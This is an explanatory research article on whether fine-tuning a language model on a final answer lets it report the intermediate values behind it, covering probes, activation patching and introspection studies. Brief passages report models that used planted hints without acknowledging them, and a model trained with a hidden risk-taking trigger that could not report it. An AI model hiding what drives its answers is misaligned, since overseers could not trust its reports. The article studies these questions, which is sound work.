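# Does fine-tuning a model on one quantity let it report the intermediate quantities behind it?

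## What does it mean for training on one quantity to carry over to another?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the developers want. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, until the wanted outputs become likely. The model's answers to other questions don't affect this adjustment.

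The right output often depends on a quantity that the output does not contain. For example, a model that names the capital of the country containing Lyon would ordinarily have to identify France first, even if its training never required it to output "France" at that point. We can still ask the model for the country. Whether fine-tuning on the final quantity improves a model's answers about the intermediate ones is an empirical question. It is hard to test because a model can answer correctly about an intermediate quantity for reasons unrelated to what it computed on the way to the final one.

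People can often check a model's final output but not the facts the model relied on to produce it. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. Its internal state may reflect that someone tampered with a camera even though the predicted footage looks fine. If training a model on outputs that people can check also taught it to correctly report the facts behind them, nobody would have to label those facts by hand.

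### A running example

Take a prompt with two tables. The first gives alpha = 17 and beta = 5, along with values for other Greek letters. The second pairs whole numbers with colours: 12 is green, 15 is blue, 22 is red, and so on. The prompt ends with the pair "alpha, beta", and the trainers want the single word "green". The rule, which no prompt ever states, is to look up both letters, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and look up the difference in the second table. Every training example has fresh tables, so memorising that 12 goes with green gets the model nowhere. (The experimenters behind *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* trained models on almost exactly this task.)

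Write x for the whole prompt, z for the difference and y for the colour. Then

z = g(x) = 17 − 5 = 12

y = h(z, x) = green

The function h takes x as well as z because the second table is part of the prompt. Here y is the target quantity, the one the trainers reward, and z is the intermediate quantity. A report of z is the model's own answer, in its output, to a question such as "Which number did you look up in the second table?" Transfer is the improvement in those reports that training on y brings about:

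transfer = (accuracy on z after training on y) − (accuracy on z before it)

For the model to answer "12", the difference has to exist somewhere inside the network, the question has to pick out that value and not 17 or 5, and whatever turns internal values into words has to have access to it. Training on "green" pushes directly only towards the existence of the value, and even that push fails if there is a shortcut, meaning a way of getting y right without computing z. (If the right colour always stood in the top row of the second table, the model could ignore the Greek letters altogether.)

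The model goes from x to "green" in one forward pass, a single run of the network from its input to its next output token, with no written working. During the run, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token of the prompt. These activations can hold several steps of a calculation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and examined which words its activations made it more likely to produce. The value 21 ranked highest first, followed by 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, ranked highest only in the final layers.

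A chain of thought is a set of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. A model allowed to write one might print "17 − 5 = 12, so green", and z would then appear in the output. But written steps are not always a reliable report of how the model reached its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used hints to the answer that researchers had planted in the prompt, but acknowledged the hints in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

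When the model writes no steps, researchers have to examine its activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a quantity from these activations. Researchers fit it on prompts for which they know the right value, then score it on held-out prompts. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) uses the name "standard probe" for a typical one, which compresses the activations to 256 components and fits a logistic regression to them. It is tested on kinds of questions that were not used to fit it.

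Patching replaces some of a model's activations to test whether the output changes accordingly. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes running the model on two versions of a prompt, storing activations from one run, repeating the other run with some of its activations replaced by the stored ones, and comparing the output with the unpatched result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies a variant of this to a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, which the model completes with "8". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the completion became "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the text.

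### Five results that look alike

People may describe any of the following by saying that the model "knows" the difference is 12.

1. A probe can read z. Fitted on other prompts, it returns 12 from the activations on this one.
2. The model uses z in producing y. Replace the internal 12 with 15, and the colour changes from green to blue.
3. The model states z for this input. Asked which number it looked up, it answers "12".
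4. The model states the general rule: subtract the smaller number from the larger, then look up the result.
5. The model learns to state z from fewer examples than an untrained control. Shown 50 examples with the difference written out, say, it reaches an accuracy for which a copy without the colour training needs 500. (The figures are invented.)

A probe can read a value at a point where the model does not use it. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, name the capital of the country that contains a given city. The prompt does not name the country, but a probe at the prompt's last token reads it with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from the twelfth layer on. Patching shows that the answer depends on the country's representation at an earlier point in the prompt, not at the last token.

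Probes can also read a value from a model's activations when the model's own answers don't reflect it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked each whether anything had changed. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007. Probes on the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. In the same test, a model fine-tuned to report such alterations got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials right.

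That clearly separates what a probe can read, what a model states, and what training can get it to state. It is weaker evidence about intermediate quantities, because an artificial disturbance is not an intermediate step in a computation, and a model might be better able to report a value it relies on. The fifth result also requires a model to learn faster than a control, which Ferrara's fine-tuned model did not have to do.

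A model could state 12, the number it looked up, without explaining where it came from, or it could recite "subtract, then look up" but get 17 − 5 wrong. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* therefore scored stating the number and stating the rule separately. One question asked the model to justify the answer it had just given, and another, in a new conversation, asked for the rules of the task.

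The distinction matters for reading other experiments too. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned models to choose between products on behalf of fictitious characters. Each character had hidden weights p₁ to p₅ on five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price, and the right choice was the product with the higher utility

U = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p₅a₅

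where a₁ to a₅ are the product's attributes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers then asked the models for the weights. In the notation above, y is the choice and the natural z is the pair of utilities for the two machines on offer. The weights are part of g, the rule that produces z, and they stay the same however many washing machines the character looks at. So a correct answer in this experiment is a case of stating the rule. It leaves open whether the model could give the utility of one particular machine.

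### What a fair test has to rule out

Suppose the fine-tuned model does answer "12". Several dull explanations would produce the same answer.

The model may have answered "12" just as often before the fine-tuning. Subtraction is one of the first things to try when given two numbers and asked for a third, and it is easy to guess if the second table lists 12 but neither 22 (17 + 5) nor 85 (17 × 5). An experimenter who tests only the trained model will mistake a lucky guess for an effect of the training. This nearly happened in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*. In a variant of the task where the rule was to add the two numbers, the trained model stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, and the experimenters realised only later that it had guessed the rule at a similar rate before any training.

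Measuring carry-over requires a suitable baseline from before training. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of the models they tested described their own preferences better than chance without fine-tuning. They guess that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. That score is not a baseline for the preferences they later trained in, because they drew the weights for those preferences at random, and an untrained model's description should match them only by luck. For the running example, a stricter comparison would be a copy fine-tuned on the same prompts with the colours shuffled. The copy would have equal exposure to tables and Greek letters, but computing a difference would not help it in training.

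A model can also score well by always giving the same answer, such as 12 when the difference is 12 in most test items. Ferrara guards against the equivalent problem by including runs in which nothing changes, so a model that always reports a change is right on every run with a real change but still scores exactly at chance overall.

The model might also work out 12 afresh when asked, since both tables are still in the prompt. If the question asks for the difference between the two numbers, any model that can subtract will answer "12", even one that reached "green" by a shortcut without computing the difference. Leaving the operation out of the question helps, but a model that has learned the rule could still apply it a second time. This would count as transfer, because training on colours made the answer possible, but it would not show that the model can report the value it used to reach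 "green".

One way to judge this is to give a second model, acting as an outside observer, the same text and the rule, and see how often it answers "12". If it does as well as the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model's answer did not require access to its own activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) includes this idea in its definition, which requires a report to be causally connected to the internal state and unavailable to third parties without special access. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second on records of that behaviour. Even with that training, the second model predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model did.

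The model could also read the second table backwards. Once "green" is in the conversation, the model can get 12 without subtracting, because 12 is the only green number in the table. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* points out the same weakness in its sorting task, where a model that can already see the sorted list can easily construct a reason for the order after the fact. Giving several numbers the same colour makes backward reading less reliable. If 12, 31 and 40 are all green, it finds 12 a third of the time.

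Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, turns the general point into a criterion called internality, under which a report does not count if one could infer it from the model's earlier outputs. Asking in a new conversation is the obvious precaution. It had little downside for Atkinson and colleagues, because what a model has learned about a character's preferences is stored in its weights and remains available in a new conversation. In the running example, however, the activations that held 12 are lost with the old conversation, and the new one has to contain both tables again, which brings back the problem of fresh calculation. Asking the question after the Greek letters and before any colour is a better compromise.

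Patching can separate most of these cases. Lindsey calls a model's description of its internal state grounded if the description would have changed had the state been different. Accuracy alone does not establish this. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its training included that sentence, without inspecting its own architecture. To test grounding here, we can run the model on a second prompt with alpha = 20, where the difference is 15 and the colour blue, then insert the activations that carry the difference into the run on the original prompt, at tokens before the question. The text still shows 17 and 5, so a model that recalculates from the tables will answer "12", while a model that draws on the stored value will answer "15".

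| Colour after the patch | Number stated after the patch | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 15 | The colour and the report both draw on the patched value |
| blue | 12 | The colour draws on it; the report comes from elsewhere, perhaps a fresh calculation |
| green | 15 | The report draws on it and the colour does not |
| green | 12 | The patch missed the value, or nothing downstream reads it |

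Without the patch, an experimenter cannot tell the first row from the second, because both models say "green" and "12". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a result close to the third row. The researchers showed a model a passage broken into lines and replaced its internal character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. This changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked how long a line was, but did not move the line breaks when they had it continue the passage. The model evidently had the line length available for both tasks, in forms separate enough that changing one did not affect the other.

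Patches can mislead too, because the activations that carry 15 may also carry a copy of the 20 from the donor prompt. The model could then subtract 5 from 20 and state "15" without using a stored difference. Shalev Merin found this problem in two-step arithmetic, where a patch that carried a copied digit along with the intermediate value changed the final answer in 28–35% of pairs. Removing the copy reduced this to 1–3%.

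## Why might training on the target make the intermediate reportable, and why might it not?

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which is large when the model gives the wanted output a low probability. Training on colours lowers the loss on y. It may also change the loss on z, for a question such as "Which number did you look up?", because both losses depend on the same weights.

Write θ for the weights, L_y for the loss on the colour and L_z for the loss on the number. The gradient ∇L_y lists, for each weight, how fast L_y rises as that weight rises. A training step moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction:

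θ_new = θ − η∇L_y

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. For a small enough step, the effect on the other loss is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

L_z(θ_new) − L_z(θ) ≈ ∇L_z · (θ_new − θ) = −η ∇L_z · ∇L_y

A gradient step on y lowers the loss on z if the gradients of the two losses have a positive inner product, and raises it if the inner product is negative. A weight contributes to the inner product only if both losses depend on it, and its contribution is positive only if moving the weight in the same direction lowers both losses.

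Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer between two examples as a positive dot product of their gradients and interference as a negative one. They point out that sharing weights creates the potential for both. The condition is symmetric, so if a step on y helps with z, a step on z helps with y. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted.

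The condition applies to one small step, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and both gradients change along the way. The condition also concerns loss rather than accuracy. Training could raise the probability of "12" from 1% to 5% while the model still answers "17".

### Which weights would have to change?

A language model's last operation multiplies its final activations by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives a score for every token. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive the same inner product for single tokens and split it into a part from this last matrix (the readout) and a part from all the layers before it (the backbone).

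The readout part is

η (g_z · g_y)(v_z · v_y)

where v_y and v_z are the final activations for the two prompts. Each g is a list with one entry per token: one minus the model's probability for the wanted token, and minus the probability for every other token. After the colour prompt, a model that has picked up the format gives nearly all its probability to colours, so g_y is close to zero at every number. After the number question, g_z is close to zero at every colour. Their product is then close to zero too, however similar the two sets of activations are. In the same way, a step on "green" barely changes the row of the matrix that produces "12", because that change is proportional to the entry for "12" in g_y.

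Training on colours can leave the part of the readout that turns internal values into number words almost unchanged. Any transfer has to come through the backbone, where the two questions may share weights even though their answers share no tokens. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that influence can travel this way. They used their formula to match English questions with their Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish translations, where the answers have fewer tokens in common. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding an approximation of the formula's backbone term to its readout term raised matching accuracy from 0.445 to 0.600 on a set of school maths problems, and from 0.488 to 0.625 on a general-knowledge test. However, a question and its translation have the same content, while "green" and 12 do not.

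### Two networks that agree on y and disagree on z

Replace the colour table with multiplication by 3, so that x = (17, 5), z = 12 and y = 3z = 36. Consider a network with only two weights, a and b, which stores one number h on the way to its output (h is now a stored value, not the lookup function of the earlier example):

h = a(17 − 5)

output = b × h

Network A has a = 1 and b = 3, so it stores 12 and outputs 36. Network B has a = −2 and b = −1.5, so it stores −24 and also outputs 36. Both give the right output for every pair of inputs, because y depends on a and b only through their product, which is 3 in each case.

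If we now attach a fixed readout that outputs h, it gives 12 for A, which is right, and −24 for B, which is wrong. More training on y cannot correct B's output, because B's loss on y is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

A single labelled example does help. Told that z is 12 for this input, B's readout can learn to multiply h by −1/2. Given 30 and 9, B then stores −42 and says "21", correctly, although nobody gave it a label for that pair. The difference was in B all along, and B used it to produce y. The readout just had the wrong scale. (One example is enough because one number was missing. A language model may spread a value over thousands of activations, and a readout for those has many more weights to learn.)

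Whether training on y produces something like A or something like B depends on the starting values of a and b. If a = 0.5 and b = 3, the network stores 6 and outputs 18. Raising a moves the output towards 36 and h towards 12, so the inner product is positive. If a = −1 and b = −1.5, the output is again 18, with the same error, but the network stores −12. Lowering a improves the output but moves h further from 12, so the inner product is negative. With squared-error loss and very small steps, the first network ends with h at about 11.6 and the second with h at about −18.7. The two networks give the same outputs on y both before and after training.

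B at least contains the difference. Suppose instead that y is whether the difference is odd. The difference of two whole numbers is odd exactly when one of them is odd and the other is even. For example, 17 and 5 are both odd, so their difference is even. A network can determine this by comparing the numbers' last digits, without subtracting.

The parity shortcut is worse than the one in which the right colour is always in the top row. Shuffling the rows would expose the colour shortcut, but no choice of inputs would expose the parity shortcut, because it gives the right answer for every pair of whole numbers. One labelled example wouldn't help either, because the stored value is only "even", which fits 2 or 40 as well as 12. A readout could still learn to state the difference, because 17 and 5 are in the prompt, but it would have to learn to subtract them itself.

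### Existing concepts may make the report free

The two-weight networks started from arbitrary weights, but a language model starts from pretraining, which included many subtractions with the answer written out. It can already name the result of a subtraction. To produce "green", fine-tuning may only need to connect the existing subtraction to the lookup in the second table. The difference would then be in the form the model already uses for saying numbers, as in network A, and nothing about training on colours would favour changing that form.

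Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for this kind of connection inside Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. In one task, from the earlier paper *Connecting the Dots*, the model trains on distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and is then asked which city it is. The city's identity (Tokyo, say) is an intermediate quantity between the codename and the distance. In another task, the model learns to output the values of a function, such as 3x + 2, that has been given a made-up name, and is then asked to describe the function.

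They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. For a closer analysis, they trained an adapter in a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay almost entirely along one direction, whatever the text. Training had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its activations. Training such a vector directly worked as well as LoRA or better on the city task, the function task and a task about attitudes to risk. In the model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely aligned with the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering", and equivalents in several other languages.

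Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, is that the base model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo, and has circuits that use it for many tasks, including naming it. Training would then only have to push the activations towards that representation.

Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. The obvious vector for turning "City 12345" into London is the average activation for "London" minus the average activation for the codename. This vector works in early layers, but the learned vectors point in very different directions from it, and retraining with a different random seed produced yet another direction. So there are many ways to get the target right, as there were for a and b. When the researchers trained adapters in every layer, the model's performance on the function and city tests was negligible, although single-layer training on the same examples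 had produced correct reports. They suggest that training a single layer worked better because it avoided overfitting.

Their clearest failure came from a model they trained to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a trigger.

These tasks also differ from the running example, where City 12345 is Tokyo in every prompt and one fixed vector can supply it. The difference between alpha and beta is 12 in one prompt and 15 in the next, and no fixed vector can supply both. At most, a fixed vector could switch on the procedure "subtract, then look up", and the model would still have to compute z for each prompt. For a quantity that varies with the input, the argument for transfer therefore also requires that the model can use a value computed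 for one kind of answer to produce another kind.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in *From Parameters to Answers*, without any fine-tuning. Their prompts name two countries, such as Kenya and China, and ask for the continent of one of them. The answer must be a noun ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or an arbitrary code that the prompt defines (Africa = "dax", Asia = "wug"). They used six questions with noun answers to compute the average activations at the end of the prompt for each continent, then subtracted one average from another, such as the African from the Asian. They added this difference to the activations on questions with adjective or code answers. If the model represents "Africa" the same way for every kind of answer, this should shift "African" towards "Asian" and "dax" towards "wug".

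The change carried over to adjectives in all three models tested. The researchers measured how much the right answer's lead over the wrong one, in log probability, shrank beyond the largest shift from eight random changes of the same size. This was 15.72 for Qwen-2.5-3B, 19.78 for Llama-3.2-3B and 46.09 for Gemma-3-4B, but these figures can't be used to rank the models because their scales differ. For codes, the researchers tried six sets per model and kept those on which the model originally answered every question correctly, which left five for Qwen, four for Llama and two for Gemma. The change carried over for only one of these sets, which was one of Qwen's.

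Taken at face value, this result is encouraging for reports in ordinary words and discouraging for a target like "green", which stands for 12 only because the prompt says so. However, the codes may have failed because the change came too late in the network to affect them, rather than because "Africa" has a separate representation for each kind of answer. Wei and colleagues made the change at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, layer 33 of 34 in Gemma and layer 28 of 28 in Llama. At those layers, the change may do little more than make particular words more likely, and "Africa" and "African" probably have similar representations. A model that has to convert "Africa" into "dax" has probably already done so by then. Repeating the test at earlier layers would help to decide between the two explanations.

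### The value may come too late

A transformer processes each token through its layers in order. At any layer, a token can draw on what earlier tokens held after the layer below, but not on anything they compute higher up. Suppose the difference first appears at layer 25, at the end of the tables. A later question about it passes through layers 1 to 24 with no access to the difference. If the model normally finds and names such values at layer 15, it will find nothing there, even though the value is ready in time for the colour lookup at layer 28. (These layer numbers are invented.)

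Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a problem of this kind in two-hop questions, whose answers depend on an unstated middle fact. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the middle fact, called the bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions and, for each model, removed those it could answer with part of the question missing. A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may not be using Lennon to reach the answer.

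To find where the bridge entity (John Lennon) appears, the researchers copied the activations at a token into a second prompt, where the model had to continue a list of names and descriptions. They then checked whether it wrote about Lennon. With activations from the last token of "Imagine", it did so in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the original question correctly. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, on questions it answered correctly, Lennon first became readable at that token around layer 9 on average. Yoko Ono became readable at the last token of the original prompt around layer 13 or 14.

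They also examined questions that the model got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own. For these questions, the bridge entity appeared later in LLaMA 3 8B, around layer 12, while information began to pass from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt earlier, around layer 7 instead of 10. On average, this transfer started before the bridge entity was readable. In LLaMA 2 13B, however, the bridge entity appeared at about the same layer whether the final answer was right or wrong.

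A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. Biran and colleagues took activations from a later layer, put them back into an earlier layer at the same token, and ran the model from there. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used. It produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases. These figures are an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve in practice, because they counted a case as a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. Still, the weights had not changed, so the knowledge needed for those answers was already in the model.

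Answering a question about z adds a step after z, much like the second hop, because the model has to find the value and turn it into a word in the remaining layers. Training on y requires the model to compute the difference before the colour lookup but doesn't reward computing it any earlier, so too few layers may remain to report it. Writing the value out would remove this problem, because a written "12" re-enters the network at the first layer, but a model that could write "12" on request could already report the value.

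### It may be somewhere else, or in another form

The layer at which an intermediate can be read depends partly on the token position. At the last token of the prompt, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity in only 25% to 75% of cases, and at later layers than at "Imagine". In the running example, the difference might exist only at the token for "beta" in the final pair. A model that answers questions about numbers by looking back at where they appear in the prompt would find 17 and 5 in the first table and have to subtract again, or it might just answer "17".

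The value may also be in the right place at the right time, but in a form that the model doesn't use to answer questions. Network B is the simplest case. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case in a working model. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in what they call the J-space, a set of internal patterns that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word later. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model also represented the passage's language in a second form, which was enough to continue in Spanish but didn't affect which language the model named.

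Values inside the J-space are much better placed to be reported, because many parts of the network can already read them. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" there, the same edit changed the model's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. If fine-tuning put the difference in the J-space, answering a question about it would be one more use of that value. But Anthropic estimates that the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it.

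Whether a value enters the J-space may depend on the kind of task. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout the text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while fluent writing and picking facts out of a passage hardly suffered. Looking up two letters, subtracting and looking up the result is multi-step reasoning, which favours transfer. But Anthropic describes continuing a Spanish passage as automatic because the model has had so much practice at it, and fine-tuning on thousands of near-identical prompts also gives a model practice. A model might first solve the colour task using values it can name, then replace them with a direct route it cannot describe. Its accuracy on z would then rise early in fine-tuning and fall again while its accuracy on y kept improving, so an experimenter who asked for z only at the end would miss the rise.

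## Does a model trained only on the target compute the intermediate at all?

A model that reaches "green" without computing 12 has no stored 12 to report. If asked, it may still subtract 5 from 17, but it would be doing that calculation for the first time. So we need to know whether the model computes an intermediate at all before asking whether it does so early enough or in the right form.

Researchers have mostly looked for unstated intermediate values in small networks trained from scratch or in pretrained models without further training. There is much less evidence from inside fine-tuned models, and results from the other two kinds of model only partly apply to them.

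### Early evidence from equations and word problems

Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (*Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, January 2023) trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 190,000 equations such as (154 − 38) − (290 − 67). The only training target was the final answer, and the network solved new equations almost perfectly. They then searched its activations for directions (fixed patterns that can be present to varying degrees) whose strength tracked a value in the equation. For equations of the form a − (b − c), the strength of one direction in the third layer correlated with b at 0.973.

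To test whether the network used this direction, the researchers made it stronger or weaker. For 617 − (555 − 602), where b is 555, this could move the output from 664 to anything between about 200 and 1,000. Each of these outputs is the right answer for some value of b (764, for instance, is right if b is 455). The strength needed to produce the answer for a given b agreed well with the strength measured when the researchers put that b into the equation. A direction in the fourth layer also tracked b, with a correlation of 0.81, but there the two strengths did not agree.

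However, b is one of the numbers in the equation. Matsumoto and colleagues count inputs as intermediate values, along with results such as 154 − 38 = 116, and the intervention they use as an example is on an input. It would be more useful to find b − c, but the network may not need to compute it, because a − (b − c) equals a − b + c.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style language models from scratch on synthetic word problems. Each problem describes many quantities that depend on one another, and the model has to find one of them. The training solutions include only the quantities needed for the answer. After a model had read the question but before it wrote anything, a probe could predict whether any given quantity was needed. The probe was right at least 99.6% of the time on problems as long as the longest in training.

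This is evidence of a plan rather than of a computed value, since the probe returns only yes or no. The researchers also probed for the quantities' values, but counted a value only after the model had written it. Their models had also trained on written solutions, which included the intermediate values.

They also found that the models tracked dependencies among quantities that were irrelevant to the question, with an accuracy of roughly 98% or more, even when the question came before the problem. No training solution required this. So a network can work out relations that its target doesn't need, but this doesn't show that it also computes values the target doesn't need.

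### Why a probe cannot settle the matter

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, probed nine pretrained models, without fine-tuning, for the values of variables in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model writes out the steps and then the answer. They fitted a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written steps predicted B, the intermediate value, with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. During the written steps, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both.

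They conclude that the models compute sub-answers while writing them. That is plausible, since a model that is about to write "B = 5" has little need to compute B earlier. They also added an equation that the answer didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5, and found that no probe read C with more than 44% accuracy. They took this as a sign that the model may not compute unnecessary values. But before the written steps, the probe read B, which the answer did need, with only 47.7% accuracy. B became much easier to read than C only once the model was writing B out.

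Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, argues in a preprint dated November 2026 that probing at the end of a prompt gives ambiguous results whether the probe succeeds or fails. Merin demonstrates this with a digit copied from the question, which requires no computation.

One test used sets of ten copies of a word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their activations at the last prompt token had to come from that digit. With the average of the ten copies subtracted from each activation, a probe identified the digit on unfamiliar kinds of problem with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth, compared with 0.10 for guessing. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27. Even after training on about 45,000 questions, the best standard probe reached only 0.52.

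The activations did contain the digit, but the ordinary probe mostly missed it. Changing a digit alters the activations only slightly, and the probe has trouble detecting that change among the much larger differences between questions. The ten-copy method doesn't replace the ordinary probe, because it needs several variants of a question and so can't be used on a single new prompt. But it shows that a probe's low accuracy is poor evidence that the digit is absent from the activations.

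The problem is milder, but still present, when prompts differ only in their numbers, as in the task with A and B. Shalev Merin repeated that experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe scored only 0.59 when reading one of the digits printed in B's equation from the last prompt token. Kudo and colleagues required a score of 0.90 to count a value as present. Their rule would count the digit as absent, although the ten-copy approach read it perfectly from the same token.

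A successful probe doesn't prove that the model computed the intermediate. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches to the word problems, and both the number of benches and their colour left a trace at the last token. If every input leaves a trace, a probe that returns 12 may be computing it from the inputs 17 and 5.

### Testing for a computed value

The preprint proposes a protocol that rules out these duller explanations one at a time. Suppose the activations seem to contain a + b.

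The model's activations might contain only separate copies of a and b. A linear probe can predict a sum from separate copies with some success, so the protocol fits the same kind of probe to the digits themselves as a baseline and counts only the accuracy above it. Any excess shows that the network has combined the two numbers somehow.

But the network may have mixed them in a way that makes many functions readable, a − b as well as a + b. So each problem has a twin with the opposite operation. In one, a friend gives Maya 13 stickers; in the other, the friend takes 13. A real intermediate should change with the operation. Let S(v) be the share of the variation in the activations that a value v accounts for, after subtracting the part that the copied inputs explain. Then

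D₊ = S(a + b) − S(a − b), on problems that need a + b

D₋ = S(a − b) − S(a + b), on problems that need a − b

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If a network simply favours sums, D₊ rises by as much as D₋ falls, and I stays the same. To pass, a network must have positive D₊ and D₋, and its I must be large compared with N, the average share of the value that each problem needs.

The threshold for I needs calibration because generic mixing can produce a positive I by accident. Shalev Merin simulated 420 sets of activations that contained copies and mixtures but no computed value. The largest I was 0.19 of N, and the protocol sets its threshold at 0.30. A fresh set of 420 simulations produced no false alarms, but a later set of 270, built for another task, produced one.

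The last test is whether the output depends on the value of a + b. It replaces only the part of the activations that carries a + b, excluding any overlap with the copied digits, with the same part from a partner prompt. The control replaces a random part instead. The model counts as using the value if the output changes to match the partner at least ten percentage points more often than in the control.

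The first version of the operation test compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variation, and it missed a value that Qwen2.5-7B was about to write as its next token. At that point a probe could read even random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 or better, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the right function from the wrong ones. The revised version passed on new problems in Qwen2.5-7B and in Mistral-7B, another pretrained model. In small networks, however, it also gave a positive result at tokens where the value was readable but had no effect on the answer. A positive result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the replacement test gives evidence about whether the model uses it.

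### Values that models compute and never write

The clearest positive result in a pretrained model comes from prompts that ask Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. Shalev Merin replaced the part of the activations that carries the country with the same part from a paired prompt, at the city's last token in layers 8, 12 and 16. The model then named the paired prompt's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Replacing all the activations there raised this to 85%, and replacing a random part reduced it to zero. The same replacements never produced the paired prompt's capital at the end of the prompt, where a probe can also read the country but the model doesn't use it.

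Qwen2.5-7B learned its geography from general text, which often names city, country and capital together, so this result can't show what training on a target alone creates. For that, the preprint turns to six-layer transformers trained from scratch. Each prompt contains two numbers p and q, an operation, some filler and a further number w. The network trains only on y:

s = (p ± q) mod 23

y = (T[s] + w) mod 23

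T is a fixed table that scrambles the numbers 0 to 22. The task is close to the running example, with T replacing the colour table, but T never changes and the network has to learn it. In all five networks, s was present at the semicolon after p and q, eight tokens before the answer. Replacing s there changed the answer to the predicted one 60 to 98 percentage points more often than a random replacement did.

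Five more networks trained on prompts of the same form but with a target that scrambles p and q separately:

y = (T₁[p] + T₂[q] ± w) mod 23

This target never requires p ± q. The networks learned the task almost perfectly, yet at every position a probe read p ± q no better than it read random functions of p and q. The prompts looked the same in both cases, so the target determined whether the networks computed p ± q. This is the most direct evidence that it matters whether the target requires the intermediate, though it comes from only five tiny networks on one artificial task.

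Neither experiment identifies the form of the stored value. T pairs each s with exactly one T[s], so a network that memorised T[s] for every combination of p and q would pass the same tests without holding s. Similarly, activations that separate 25 countries also separate their 25 capitals. The edit described earlier is better evidence that a model stores the country, because changing France to China altered Claude's answers about the language, continent and currency as well as the capital. The difference matters for a model that has to report s, because T[s] is the wrong number.

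### Right answers without a separate sub-answer

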